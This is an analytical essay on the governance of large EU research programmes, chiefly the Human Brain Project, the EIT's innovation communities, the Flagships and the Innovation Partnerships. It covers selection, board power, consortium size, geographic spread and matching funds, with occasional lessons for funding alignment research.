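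The comparison with the Human Genome Project is a serious argument, because many biologists opposed that project and its success proved them wrong. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project's goals had been well defined and its obstacles mostly technological. I think they were right, because biologists could tell when they had sequenced a genome and did not have to agree on a theory of genetics first. Neuroscientists had no agreed test for when they had simulated a brain.

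Frackowiak's comparison of the project to "a CERN for the brain" has held up better. Frégnac and Laurent objected that CERN, unlike the project in 2014, provides shared instruments for testing carefully constructed hypotheses. By its end, though, the project mainly offered shared tools and data.

Markram's claim that the critics were a minority of participants may have been true, but it left out the laboratories that had refused to join or had already left, which were the most likely to object.

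The project also had a scientific case. Haueis and Slaby explain in *Brain in the Shell* that its leaders believed neuroscientists had already produced most of the data they needed. Most laboratories study one level of the brain, such as single cells or whole regions, and their different methods make the results hard to combine. A large project could set common standards and link the levels in shared models. Even Dayan and Mainen supported the computing tools and the integration of data. But they disagreed with the project's leaders about whether simulation could replace new experiments, which Haueis and Slaby say most neuroscientists regard as the main way to understand the brain.

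Some of the opposition rested on a misunderstanding. Carrozza and colleagues report that neuroscientists expected the project to absorb all EU and national funding for their field for as long as it ran. But the EU's share came from a programme meant to promote new information technology, and the project had always been partly about computers. Pipa and colleagues blame early "miscommunications, or misunderstandings", among other troubles, for a partial polarisation of the field that persisted in 2024.

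This is true but incomplete. If neuroscientists misunderstood the project, it was partly because its leaders had advertised it as a way to understand the brain and cure its diseases. Misunderstanding also cannot explain the conflicts of interest or the removal of 18 laboratories.

### How a single large prize caused the dispute

The large Flagship awards, given by open competition, rewarded applicants for promising a great deal. Ebell told Scientific American that somebody in a meeting asks for a more exciting text, the promises grow, and eventually even the scientists repeat them. He had an incentive to criticise the leadership he replaced, but he also blamed the politicians and the money. The mediators also concluded that the project had raised unrealistic expectations and lost scientific credibility as a result.

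The Graphene Flagship won the same competition and had little trouble, so the prize alone does not explain the dispute. Graphene researchers wanted to turn a known material into products, which did not require them to settle a basic disagreement about how to study it. The flagship also spread control more widely by putting the leaders of all its subprojects on the executive board. The danger was greater for the Human Brain Project because its field was divided over method and the winning plan depended on one side being right. Alignment researchers also disagree about which methods can work, so a single very large alignment award would carry a similar risk.

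Once the project had won, its leaders controlled what happened next. The Commission negotiated each phase with the existing consortium, so nobody else could bid for the work. The project would also decide which nationally funded teams could become partners. Frégnac and Laurent doubted that all the existing partners had seen the 180-page draft of the agreement for the second phase.

Researchers who disagreed could leave, but each departure made the problem worse because those who remained were more likely to agree with the project's leaders. According to the open letter, some laboratories had refused to join because the approach was too narrow, others had left during the first phase, and the project had then narrowed further.

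Researchers who stayed had weak means of objecting. The project's own advisory boards acknowledged that opaque management had caused some of the tension. They recommended that subproject leaders elect the executive committee for terms of at most three years, and that the chair not lead a subproject. Markram agreed only in the week or so around the open letter. Mainen also objected that the changes gave no voice to neuroscientists outside the project, whose field it was reshaping.

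The official in charge of the Flagships told Nature that the Commission monitored them closely and had the power to intervene. But Theil found that the Commission did not mention the project's governance problems until after the letter, and its reviewers were anonymous, so researchers could not easily bring their concerns to them.

Public protest brought down the executive committee in less than eight months. It succeeded partly because the signatories were numerous and eminent, and partly because the project needed them to apply for national grants. A smaller field would have had less influence, as would researchers whose money or data the programme did not need.

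American neuroscientists had a similar dispute, but they got to argue about the goal before most of the money was awarded. President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, a large programme of brain research, in April 2013, and many neuroscientists worried that it was vague and would take money from other work. Its organisers paused it and appointed 15 leading brain researchers, who spent a year defining the programme with the help of public workshops. Teams then competed for grants through ordinary peer review. Theil concluded in 2015 that this had gone much better, though that was an early judgement about a programme in a single country.

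### Choosing topics from below or from above

Carrozza and colleagues concluded from the Human Brain Project that future Flagships should have objectives that are relevant to the research communities involved, achievable, and supported by both those communities and the member states. The plan to simulate the whole brain failed at least the last two of these criteria. The 2013 jury could judge whether a plan looked achievable, but the selection process did not directly test whether the wider field supported it. The process also gave little weight to national priorities, even though national funders were supposed to pay for much of the work.

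Requiring support from the field favours ideas that are already popular. Judging by the reaction of biologists at the time, the Human Genome Project might not have met this requirement. A funder that wants to back unpopular ideas would do better to insist on objectives that outsiders can check and to start with smaller awards. Support matters more when the programme relies on the field for money or data, as the Flagships did.

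The Commission called its method for choosing the first two Flagships bottom-up, because researchers proposed the subjects. However, the views of the group that proposed the Human Brain Project differed greatly from those of the field as a whole.

The Commission took a more top-down approach to the third, the Quantum Flagship, which was to develop technologies such as quantum computers and secure communication. It announced the subject in April 2016, with a planned budget of €1 billion over ten years, and national ministers welcomed the idea in May. That September it appointed 24 people, half from universities and research institutes and half from industry, to consult the field and the member states and propose a research agenda and a way of governing the Flagship, which was due to start in 2018. The main difference is that the Commission chose the topic before a broad group planned the work,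 whereas one consortium had proposed the Human Brain Project's topic, written its plan and received its money.

The quantum approach probably lowers the risk of a revolt, but the comparison is imperfect because much of the agreement existed before the Commission chose the topic. The EU had already funded quantum technologies for almost 20 years, and 26 countries were coordinating their research in the area. Top-down selection also favours fields that officials and companies already know, and members of a planning group may well later apply for the money. Carrozza and colleagues wrote before the Quantum Flagship began, so they could not say whether it would run better.

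They recommended combining the two approaches, and thought small pilot projects were a useful first step where a field had not yet agreed that it needed a Flagship. The Commission was already moving in this direction. In 2016 it asked the public for ideas and received 24, which it discussed with national governments, scientists and industry in December. It planned to put four to six subjects into a competition for pilot funding in 2018.

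Better selection would not have prevented all of the Human Brain Project's problems. The original proposal that neuroscientists signed up to included cognitive neuroscience and experiments on animals, but the executive committee cut or reduced both after the project was selected. A field can support a goal at the start and lose it later if a few people are free to change it. Carrozza and colleagues separately recommended that every Flagship have outside advisers who could challenge its direction and examine its detailed work plans.

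## Who decides

Three people in the Human Brain Project had enough power to drop a whole branch of its research. The Innovation Partnerships, by contrast, had so many groups that participants could not tell which one had made a given decision. The KICs and the Flagships had both problems to some degree.

### The Innovation Partnerships

Each partnership had a steering group of senior people from governments, companies, research bodies and user organisations, chaired by one to three European Commissioners. In most partnerships, the members' aides, known as sherpas, drafted the agendas and papers. Action groups or operational groups then worked on particular problems, such as preventing falls among older people.

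Aho and colleagues found that this structure had discouraged many participants from staying active. "There is such a thing as the maximum size of the team", one told them. Others withdrew because the process seemed to consist mainly of discussion.

The dates in their report are consistent with the complaint about size. The table shows how many months each steering group took to produce its plan, counted from launch for the ageing partnership and from endorsement by national ministers for the other four.

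| Partnership | Steering group members | Commissioners in the chair | Months to a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart cities | 24 | 3 | 7 |
| Water | 27 | 1 | 6 |
| Ageing | 29 | 2 | 6 |
| Raw materials | 36 | 3 | 11 |
| Agriculture | 42 | 2 | 13 |

The two largest groups took about twice as long as the three smallest. Five cases are too few to establish that size was the cause, since people may find it harder to agree about farming or mining than about water. The raw materials group also lost four months before its first meeting.

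The finished plans concentrated on strategy and gave little guidance on the next steps. Participants did not know what part the sherpas would play in selecting projects, when the invitations to pledge work would close, or why a partnership had accepted some pledges and turned down others. Decisions stalled mostly between agreeing on priorities and choosing who would do what.

Some participants thought that the Commission had an overbearing influence on the plans, yet its coordination of the partnerships was weak. It had no single unit for all five, only officials from the departments in charge of each subject, who disagreed about what the partnerships should focus on. One purpose of a partnership was to get rules changed when they kept new products off the market, but without a single unit it was not obvious where to send such requests.

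The steering groups had little authority. Some participants questioned how the Commission had picked the members, which gave the groups' recommendations less weight. The partnerships were voluntary and had little legal structure, so they could not hold governments to their promises, and national participation was limited and falling. Most interviewees had liked the absence of new money, but it also left the steering groups with nothing to withhold from members who did not deliver.

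The panel traced part of the partnerships' "underperformance" to the way their governance had developed, although interviewees generally thought the structure effective and flexible and valued its bottom-up ideas. Some working groups did very well, usually because they had a strong chain of command and a clear division of responsibility.

Its main remedy was a professional design team. The President of the Commission would personally choose the members from among Europe's most experienced innovators, and the team would answer at political level. It would sit inside the Commission but have considerable autonomy. It would describe the system a partnership wanted, for example in the care of older people, and plan the steps from the present one. Each partnership would also have a "front person" with enough standing to push changes through several policy areas.

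The panel also warned that vested interests could capture the partnerships. Some participants worried that certain partners had already written their niche interests into the targets. Opening the partnerships to everyone would not prevent this, because organisations that knew the EU system well had an advantage whether or not they contributed much. Some small companies struggled to take part because nobody reimbursed their travel. The panel wanted partnerships to seek out newcomers and to have internal safeguards against capture, but did not say what the safeguards should be.

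A design team might have made the partnerships more coherent, but it would have added another layer to a structure that people were leaving because it had too many. The panel did not propose abolishing any existing group, and it also recommended a dedicated Commission structure, annual debates among national ministers, and national support groups. The team would have depended on the President's continued interest and would still have had no money.

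### The EIT and its supervisors

The EIT did have money, and on paper its chain of authority was short. The Commission's education and culture department supervised it. The Commission also appoints the members of its governing board, as the EIT noted when four joined, and the board decided how much each KIC received. EIT staff in Budapest checked the KICs' plans and results.

The Commission put its education department in charge of the EIT because it thought the weakest link in European innovation was between universities and business. But most spending on EIT-supported activities went to innovation projects and business creation. The research and industry departments, which knew most about those subjects, had no unit responsible for the EIT, and the European Court of Auditors found little evidence that they were actively involved.

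The Commission replied that the education department coordinated the others. It cited a yearly one-day conference with workshops, informal meetings when necessary, and a formal consultation of all departments on the EIT's three-year work programme. This is little coordination for a body of the EIT's size. But having one department in charge gave the EIT a clear line of responsibility that the Innovation Partnerships lacked, and the auditors did not trace any particular bad decision to the arrangement.

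The arrangement has also lasted. All four Commission representatives in the EIT's (2025) board minutes came from the education department. The same department leads the European Commission's 2026 call for evidence, *Revision of the EIT Regulation and of the Strategic Innovation Agenda*.

The Commission had meant the EIT, created in 2008, to be financially autonomous by 2010, but in 2015 it still was not. Other EU research bodies created in the same year became autonomous within three years. The education department blamed "the limited leadership and managerial abilities of the EIT management".

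This was partly true. When external evaluators reported on the EIT in May 2011, it was on its third head in just over three years, and two of the first three lasted only ten months each. The fourth stayed for three years, and an acting director took over in August 2014. Three senior staff lost their jobs in 2013. But the education department shares the blame, because its director of resources ran the EIT for the first 18 months and the department supervised it throughout.

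The EIT did not sign its 2015 grant agreements with the KICs until June of that year, partly because it could not sign them without the Commission's approval, which took longer than usual. The KICs had also asked for more time to clarify new rules.

The EIT was also short of staff. It had between 40 and 50 from 2011 to 2014, and 25 of the 40 employed at the end of 2011 had left within three years. At the end of 2013, 30% of its posts were vacant. One reason was pay, which EU rules adjust to the local cost of living, so staff in Budapest earned almost 30% less than colleagues in Brussels. By 2015 the vacancy rate had fallen to 16%. However, there was no plan to increase the number of posts significantly, even though the number of KICs had grown from three to five and the budget was almost nine times that of the previous period.

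Each KIC had one project officer at the EIT. The auditors pointed out that a KIC's yearly budget could reach €400 million, whereas staff on comparable FP7 themes each managed between €12.5 million and €20.4 million. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the €400 million must include the partners' own spending. The EIT's grants to all three KICs over five years came to only a little more than that. The shortage of expertise is a more serious criticism. When the EIT assessed the KICs' results for 2013, it had no senior official in charge of innovation and relied on outside experts for part of the work.

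An agency in this position finds it hard to refuse costs. Before 2015 the EIT rarely rejected them because of poor performance. Its own assessments often recorded that a KIC had missed objectives, but it paid the final grant anyway. The Commission replied that the EIT had become stricter and had recently rejected more than €1.5 million of one KIC's costs. That is roughly 2% of what an established KIC received on average for 2016, so the rejection was mainly a warning.

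Criticism of the EIT's structure continued in December 2024. *Call for change to EIT in FP10* (Science|Business, 2024) reports that Christian Ehler, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed restructuring it. Several colleagues from his party group supported him. The EIT's board has defended its central role by arguing that the first three KICs could not have become financially independent without its strategic guidance, Science|Business reported. The board may be right, but this is its assessment of its own contribution.

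### Autonomy inside the KICs

The strongest defence of the EIT's design is that KIC partners valued their autonomy. The European Court of Auditors noted that EU law gave the KICs "substantial overall autonomy" over their organisation, membership, agenda and working methods. In a traditional EU programme, officials set the topics and researchers apply. A KIC could choose its own activities, add projects during the year by amending its plan, and move money between activities under the same budget heading without asking the EIT. This makes sense when the people in the KIC know the technology and the market, which the officials supervising them often do not.

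The KICs' autonomy from the EIT left partners to judge each other's proposals. In some cases a partner sat on the committee that reviewed proposals and selected projects. Partners who submitted proposals were not always told which ones had won. One partner complained that "a couple of influential partners" shared out the funds among themselves, and another called assessment by partners a conflict of interest. The Commission answered that the KICs had clear selection procedures, and the auditors agreed that the process was generally well documented. But documentation does not stop decision-makers from favouring themselves, and many partners doubted that selection was fair.

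Partners could therefore value the KICs' autonomy from Budapest and Brussels and still distrust how their own KIC used it, because some partners had power over others. The most influential partners in a KIC had the most to gain from both its independence and its internal arrangements.

A seat on a KIC's governing board did not guarantee influence over its projects. Large companies sat on all three boards, including Philips and Nokia at the digital KIC and Total at the energy KIC, yet companies complained that universities' needs drove the agenda. In the first three years, the KICs abandoned some joint projects, or got no tangible results from them, partly because they had chosen topics to suit higher education. They then required every project to have a potential market application. This correction counts in favour of autonomy, although the Commission says that changes to the EIT's guidelines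 also contributed.

The KICs were less willing to change how they governed themselves. In 2015 the EIT tried to introduce a code of conduct with governance principles, along with new intellectual property rules. Both met so much resistance that the EIT had to postpone the new partnership agreements, which it and the KICs were signing in early 2016. A decade later the EIT's board was still asking for a "more prescriptive, standardised governance system" for the KICs, according to ERA-LEARN's *EIT Governing Board has released a Vision Paper on EIT's role* (2025).

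### The Flagships' three boards

For the Flagships, the European Commission designed three new bodies in 2014 to connect the Core Projects with the governments that it hoped would pay half the cost:

- A Framework Partnership Board for each Flagship would bring together the Commission and the Core Project's consortium. They would exchange information and discuss each other's commitments, the progress of the work and the selection of Partnering Projects.
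- A Board of Funders would bring together the Commission and the participating countries. They would discuss progress, compare their programmes and try to synchronise their funding.
- A Flagship Governance Forum would add the researchers to the Commission and the countries. The Commission described it as a "non-binding discussion forum".

These bodies could discuss almost anything, but their remits gave them no clear power to decide. The Board of Funders came closest, because the Commission wanted its members to be officials at the level where countries planned their research budgets. But its remit didn't let it commit a country's money or change a Core Project's plans.

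The consortium maintained the research plan and had the final say on which outside projects could join as Partnering Projects. The Commission decided about every two years whether to fund the next phase. The participating countries approved the general terms for Partnering Projects and controlled their own grants, but the consortium could still turn down a project that a government was paying for.

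The boards were also slow to appear, although the Commission had expected all of them to be working in 2015. The Board of Funders first met that September, almost two years after the Flagships began, with 35 representatives from 28 countries. FLAG-ERA had filled the gap until then. By October 2016, according to Carrozza and colleagues, the board had met three more times and included 33 countries. Nobody had formally set up the other two bodies. Their absence seems to have made little difference, probably because they had so little to decide. The Commission and the Flagships worked closely together anyway, and FLAG-ERA's workshops served much the same purpose as the forum.

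The panel was more concerned about the consortia. By 2016 both had separated strategy from daily management more clearly, and the panel thought their governance had become more fit for purpose. But it believed that strategic management required a "committed and detached management board" that set priorities according to results and could more easily change the research direction and the consortium's membership. The outside advisers it recommended would also compare the research with work elsewhere in the world, whereas earlier advisers had usually commented only on general strategy.

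The Graphene Flagship shows why a consortium finds this difficult to do for itself. Its representatives told the panel that they had to navigate the interests of more than 100 partners for every two-year funding proposal. Leaders who need all those partners to agree to the next proposal have a strong reason to keep each partner's share roughly the same. The Commission added to this pressure by designing the programme to keep its membership fairly stable for ten years.

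The panel formally recommended only advisory boards and a separation between advice and daily management. Its explanation included a stronger measure, a detached board with power over the consortium. Advisers can tell a consortium that one of its research teams is failing, but the consortium can ignore them. The Graphene Flagship did plan to have outside experts help assess its work packages in each funding cycle, which would at least give its leaders independent grounds for cutting one.

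### When a board can refuse its own members

Two opposite faults recur in these schemes. Insiders on the KICs' selection committees and the Human Brain Project's executive committee could influence the award of money to their own organisations. In the Innovation Partnerships and the Flagships' outer boards, many people had a say but few could settle anything. Fixing one fault can easily worsen the other, because adding governments, companies and outside scientists makes it harder for a small group to control a programme but also slows decisions. The Flagships had both faults because the EU placed broad discussion bodies around a consortium that kept most of the power over its own work.

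A board's ability to say no to the people it funds matters more than its size. It will struggle to say no if its members compete for the money. Asking a member to leave the room while the board discusses their proposal is not enough, because the remaining members know that the same person will judge theirs next time.

A board also needs something it can realistically withhold. The Innovation Partnerships' steering groups had nothing to withhold. The Commission could refuse to renew a Flagship, but that would have ended the work of hundreds of researchers, many of them blameless, so the threat was credible only in a crisis. The power to stop one weak project is more useful because a board can use it often.

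The members of the EIT's governing board came from outside the KICs, and the board awarded 40% of the KICs' 2015 grants by competition. But the European Court of Auditors found that, in effect, future plans counted as much as past performance, so a KIC could make up for poor results with promises. The board also relied on an understaffed office to find out what the KICs had achieved.

The EIT had another weakness, which the auditors did not discuss. Until late 2014 it had only three KICs, so closing one would have removed a third of its programme. A funder with so few recipients depends on them almost as much as they depend on it. A funder with a hundred smaller grants can end several every year without putting itself at risk.

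Independent judges often know less about the work than people with a stake in the money, as with the outside experts the EIT relied on and the Human Brain Project's jury, which was short of neuroscientists. This problem is harder in a small field such as alignment research, where many of the best-qualified judges will want to apply for the grants themselves.

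## How widely money and topics are spread

A board that finds it hard to refuse its own members tends to give each of them something, so after a few funding rounds the programme has many topics and many partners. Evaluators criticised the Innovation Partnerships and parts of the Human Brain Project for spreading themselves too widely, but criticised the EIT for concentrating its money too much.

### What specialisation buys

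Each research topic has some fixed costs, such as collecting data, buying instruments and hiring people who understand the subject. If these come to €4 million per topic, a programme with €30 million has €26 million left for research if it chooses one topic and €10 million if it chooses five. Choosing one topic also helps the funder, whose staff can learn the subject well enough to judge it. Concentrating on a few places has similar advantages, since neighbouring laboratories can share equipment and notice each other's mistakes.

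These gains have limits. A funder that doesn't know which of five approaches will work takes a large risk by backing only one. Concentrating money on a few laboratories also brings diminishing returns. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, compared the groups of 398 lead researchers in the UK life sciences. Larger groups published more, but less than in proportion to their size. The three calculated that a funder would gain more from adding small groups than from enlarging existing ones, unless a postdoc or PhD student cost less than a fifth as much as a group leader.

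Governments push pooled programmes towards breadth for political reasons, whatever the scientific case. If five governments have five different priorities, a programme on only one of them gives the other four little reason to pay, while a programme on all five gives each government something to show at home. Gros (2025) similarly argues in *Can Horizon Europe help to close the competitiveness gap?* that it is hard to coordinate national research budgets in the EU, because research money is always tight and politicians are reluctant to put aside a national priority for a European one. *Funding Ideas, not Companies*, from Gros's institute at Bocconi University (IEP@BU), describes member states as dominating the research agendas of Horizon's collaborative programmes. Countries find it easier to specialise on their own. Gros credits the success of the smaller northern EU countries partly to specialisation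 and partly to inviting foreign experts to judge proposals.

### Programmes with too many topics

The Innovation Partnerships had no budget to divide, so they were not forced to choose between topics. A number of participants told Aho and colleagues that many partnerships had no clear order of priority and had tried to cover too much. The water partnership had ten major challenges but no overall goal for society to help rank them. The ageing partnership had such a goal, two extra years of healthy life, which critics called a slogan. The goal was so broad that almost any project in health or social care could be said to serve it.

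Some participants thought an independent check of the targets would have helped. The group's own criteria for launching new partnerships would probably have helped less, because none of them would make a partnership narrower. The criteria required prospects for breakthrough innovation, wide-ranging partnering, action at European level and new competitive advantages.

The Human Brain Project broadened in some ways even after the mediators advised it to narrow its work. Its original proposal did not mention AI, but the project later added research on brain-inspired AI, which the 2024 panel found fragmented. Pipa and colleagues explain that this research combined so many disciplines that the partners found it unusually hard to work together. They split into small groups that ran different experiments in parallel. Leading journals published many of the results, but the work had little direct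 effect on the applications the project had in mind.

Robotics was in the plan from the start and had similar trouble, so the late addition of AI cannot be the whole explanation. The robotics teams built a platform that connects simulated brains to real or virtual robots, but they only partly linked it to the project's own brain models. By the end, the project had produced only a few examples of the platform and the models working together.

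The project's platforms for hospital data allow a rough comparison between a broad design and a narrow one. The Medical Informatics Platform was supposed to let researchers analyse patient data from hospitals in many countries without moving the data. It covered conditions from epilepsy and stroke to dementia and mental illness. Mortensen and Lippert (2018), in *HBP Flagship state of play*, reported that after almost five years seven hospitals had installed it and three had contributed data, from 6,345 patients. A later platform took only recordings from electrodes inside the skull, and the panel thought this smaller start worked better. The builders of the second platform could also learn from the first, so its narrower scope may not fully explain the better result.

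Several teams can work productively on one topic if they share a test. Groups in the project tried to simulate the same kind of small circuit in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at the speed of a living brain. Some used supercomputers, some graphics processors and others the project's neuromorphic machines. SpiNNaker, one of the neuromorphic machines, was the first to achieve important results, and the others later matched it with much newer technology. The duplication was useful because it let the groups compare their methods.

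### The arithmetic of a large consortium

The Human Brain Project's €607 million averages about €0.39 million per year for each of its 155 institutions over ten years. The EU's €406 million share of that averages about €0.26 million. Either amount would pay for only a handful of researchers, but both are high by EU standards. Marc Lemaître, who heads the Commission's research department, told a conference in February 2026 that the average EU collaborative project has 11 participants and €4 million for four years, Science|Business reported. That is about €90,000 per participant per year.

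The number of possible working relationships in a consortium grows much faster than the number of partners. N partners can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 partners can form 45 pairs, 20 can form 190 and 155 can form 11,935.

*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a paper on research funding, uses this formula to explain why large consortia often work together in name only. It suggests that five to ten partners can often coordinate directly. This range is a practitioner's judgement, but the paper also proposes warning signs a funder could measure, such as meeting hours that grow faster than shared technical progress.

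The averages for the Human Brain Project leave out a lot of variation. The 155 institutions were probably not all members at once, since Mortensen and Lippert counted 116 in June 2018, about a third of them German or British. The EU's grant of €89 million for April 2016 to March 2018 works out at about €0.38 million per institution per year if there were about 116 members then too, which is well above the ten-year average for EU money. The partners are unlikely to have received equal shares, because a supercomputing centre costs far more to run than a single university team.

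Most of the 11,935 pairs never needed to work together. In 2018 the project had 116 institutions and 12 subprojects. If the institutions had been divided evenly, each subproject would have had about ten members and 45 pairs. The project would then have needed about 540 working relationships within subprojects and 66 between them, instead of one for each of the 6,670 possible pairs of institutions. The real number was probably higher, since a large institution could work in several subprojects. But dividing the work this way makes it easier for teams to ignore what happens in other subprojects, which was one of the project's main weaknesses. Its six co-design projects reconnected the subprojects without requiring everyone to work with everyone else.

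### What studies of consortium size have found

Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities coordinated their work less and had fewer results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects did better when researchers divided responsibilities clearly and shared knowledge.

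The same researchers had earlier studied 62 projects, in work summarised in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*. Projects that spanned more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but projects with more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced the problem only slightly.

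These findings don't fit well with the 2024 panel's view that the mix of disciplines fragmented the Human Brain Project's AI work. The project combined many disciplines with many institutions, so its record alone can't show which caused the trouble. If Cummings and Kiesler are right, a funder that wants several disciplines in one project should look for institutions that have all of them. However, researchers may bring in more universities when a problem is harder, and harder problems would produce fewer results anyway.

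In a newer European study, Gros matched companies that had taken part in Horizon 2020 or Horizon Europe with their financial records, giving about 200,000 yearly observations. To isolate the effect of a grant, he looked at companies that had taken part in only one project and followed them for up to six years after it began. Half of them had fewer than 31 employees, and the average grant was close to €500,000.

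Revenue and employment at companies in large collaborative projects rose for about three years and then fell back to where they had started. The gains lasted for companies in small consortia and for companies that won grants alone, though the estimate for the second group was imprecise. Gros blames the size of the consortia and suggests that the EU treat its formal minimum, three participants from three countries, as the effective limit.

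This evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. Companies with a single project received less than €4 billion of the roughly €20 billion that went to companies. Companies that joined small consortia may also have been closer to having a product to sell. Revenue and employment are poor measures of research that mainly produces papers, data or tools. *Funding Ideas, not Companies* also reports no lasting benefit from large collaborations, but it comes from the same institute as Gros's work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

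Gros puts the average size of these consortia at close to 20, while Lemaître put it at 11. One may have averaged over projects and the other over partners, which would give large consortia more weight. If half of all projects had four partners and half had 18, the average project would have 11 partners, but the average partner would be in a consortium of more than 15.

Large collaborations look better in citation data. *Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research* (2019) identified 3,927 consortia that had published at least three articles each between 1996 and 2018. Research by large consortia usually had several times the world average citation impact, but the number of articles a consortium published had almost no correlation (0.072) with their average impact. The comparison with the world average is biased in the consortia's favour, because papers with many authors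 have more people to cite and publicise them, and unsuccessful consortia are less likely to keep publishing.

Interviewees for the UK government's *Evaluation of UK participation in H2020* agreed that international collaboration produced much better science than national funding alone, because it gave researchers access to people, expertise and facilities that the UK did not fully have. This is a good reason to choose a partner that has something the others need, but not to add partners just to represent more countries or make an application look more impressive.

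Some large consortia also collaborate less than they appear to. In Science|Business' *How to balance clout with precision in EU research partnerships*, Carlos Härtel, a former chief technology officer of GE Europe, compared them to hunting parties that catch the money together and then "eat it separately". Similarly, the European Court of Auditors found that in some of the KICs' joint projects, each partner did its own part and did not know how the rest had developed.

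A funder can spread money widely without creating large consortia, for example by giving 100 small grants to 100 independent teams, which only have to read each other's papers. The findings of Cook and colleagues favour that kind of breadth, while those of Cummings and Kiesler and of Gros are evidence against combining the recipients in one project.

### Who received the EIT's money

The EIT had a broad membership but gave most of its money to a small part of it. The auditors published these figures for 2010–2014:

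| | Climate KIC | Energy KIC | Digital KIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners active in EIT-funded work | 205 | 230 | 114 |
| Share of EIT money received by the top ten partners | 55% | 65% | 49% |
| Partners that received less than €500,000 | 76% | 85% | 52% |
| Partners that received less than €100,000 | 40% | 58% | 20% |
| Share of EIT money received by the top five countries | 88% | 85% | 79% |

In the energy KIC, each of the top ten partners received on average about 40 times as much as each of the others. More than half of the partners received less than €20,000 a year, which is not enough to employ a researcher. Many of them probably took part mainly by attending meetings.

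The auditors attributed the concentration to universities' large role in all the KICs' activities and to the dominance of core partners involved from the beginning. They did not find that the allocation was unfair, but wanted the EIT to monitor it, particularly because some partners sat on the committees that selected projects.

If the best teams were the first to join, concentrating money on ten partners provides the specialisation that pooled programmes usually lack, and means fewer people have to coordinate. But it is favouritism if the founding partners just kept the money for themselves. The EIT could have investigated this by having outside reviewers score proposals from core partners and from others without knowing who wrote them.

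Across all three KICs, five countries received 73% of the money: the Netherlands (24%), Germany (15%), France (13%), Sweden (12%) and the United Kingdom (9%). Of the 12 countries that joined the EU between 2004 and 2007, only Poland (4%) and Hungary (2%) received any. The auditors warned that this could entrench a "two-speed Europe". They did not compare these shares with how much research each country does. That would have been a better test, because Germany, France and the United Kingdom would do well in almost any competition on merit. The Netherlands' share is more surprising, since the country received far more than Germany but has only about a fifth of Germany's population.

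Companies made up 56% of KIC partners but received 24% of the EIT's money, so the average company received about a quarter as much as the average non-company partner. Only two of the 40 largest recipients were companies. The auditors thought business involvement could be better, though they acknowledged that funding is not the only way to measure it. Some companies join for other reasons, such as meeting graduates they might hire. A large company that pays its own way also costs taxpayers less than one that needs a grant. The low share is more worrying for small and medium-sized companies, which received less than 5%, although only one KIC had data on them.

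### Excellence and cohesion

Research-intensive universities generally want funding to be more concentrated. Research Professional News' *University group warns collaborative research is “overprogrammed” in Horizon Europe* reports a complaint by the League of European Research Universities that the EU is spreading money for collaborative research too thinly. The league's members would probably win much of the money if the EU concentrated it. But Lemaître has made a similar criticism from inside the Commission, saying that too many calls for proposals end up funding just two or three projects.

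Countries with weaker research systems have the opposite complaint. Horizon grants go to the best proposals, and according to The Brussels Times' *EU audit*, researchers in these countries struggle to compete with those from stronger systems. *Proposal success in Horizon 2020* (2020) used the EU's evaluation data to show that consortia with more experience, better reputations and a large share of Western European partners had better chances of winning. A country with few experienced teams therefore wins less and gains little experience for the next competition.

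The EU tries to break this circle with "widening" measures, which it introduced in Horizon 2020. Teaming helps an institution in a weaker system build or modernise a research centre with a leading partner abroad. Twinning links an institution to stronger ones elsewhere, and ERA Chairs pay for a leading researcher to join an institution and build a team. COST funds networks of researchers.

The European Commission says that widening measures received about 1% of Horizon 2020's budget and will receive 3.3% of Horizon Europe's. The European Court of Auditors (2022) reported an increase from €935 million to €2.95 billion. The eligible countries stayed the same, except that Greece replaced Luxembourg. Luxembourg, one of Europe's richest countries, had qualified because the measures target weak research performance, not low income.

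The results so far are mixed. The European Court of Auditors found that the measures were well designed but that countries had taken part unevenly. It concluded that lasting change would depend mostly on national governments. Science|Business reported that the innovation gap between EU countries has barely narrowed since 2012, and one of its interviewees doubted that the programme had created many new networks.

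Palmowski is more optimistic in *Research strength is growing across Europe*. Cyprus, Latvia, Estonia, Slovenia, Portugal and Malta each won more Horizon 2020 money per researcher than Germany or France. Widening measures accounted for a third of the increase in the eligible countries' share of EU research funding, and the rest came from other parts of the programme. But the eight countries that won the least per researcher had all joined the EU since 2004. The countries that did best overall also tended to do best in the widening measures, perhaps because the measures helped them or because they were better at applying for everything.

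Some efforts to include more countries conflict with the evidence on consortium size. Since 2023, a "hop-on" scheme has let institutions in widening countries join collaborative projects already under way. This brings in newcomers quickly, but it makes consortia larger and adds partners that did not help design the work. The EIT instead set aside 10% of the KICs' competitive funding from 2016 for a regional innovation scheme.

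One argument for widening is that good ideas can come from anywhere. Gros points out that an EU-wide call reaches a larger pool of ideas than 27 national calls, and that Horizon can be an innovative company's main source of money in countries that spend little on research. The main argument against widening is that stronger laboratories would probably produce better research sooner with the same money, and that the EU already has much larger funds for regional development.

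The political case for widening is stronger, because governments that get little back from a shared fund may stop paying into it or demand a formal geographic return like the European Space Agency's. Setting aside 3.3% of the budget for widening costs the programme relatively little and leaves most of the rest open to competition on merit.

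## Matching money from partners and governments

Founders of pooled programmes usually promise that each public euro will draw in others from companies, universities or national treasuries. The promise makes a programme easier to approve, because a minister would rather hear that €1 of EU money produces €5 of research than that it produces €1. Asking partners to pay also makes a funder less likely to support something nobody wants, because a company that puts its own money into a project probably believes in it.

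Leverage is the outside money a programme claims to have drawn in per euro of its own. It differs from additionality, the extent to which something would not have happened without the programme. Suppose a company already plans to spend €30 million on battery research. A programme gives it €10 million for a related project, and the company reports the €30 million as its contribution. The leverage is 3, but the company has spent nothing extra. If the grant had instead persuaded a second company to spend €5 million that it would otherwise have kept, the leverage would be 0.5, but the programme would have achieved more. A funder that prefers high leverage will therefore tend to choose the projects that least need its money.

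### The EIT's 25% rule

The EIT could pay up to the full cost of an individual activity but no more than a quarter of a KIC's total costs. Both limits could hold only because the total included complementary activities, which partners paid for from other sources and reported to the EIT. The European Court of Auditors gives the figures for the first three KICs in 2010–2014:

1. The EIT paid the KICs €460 million.
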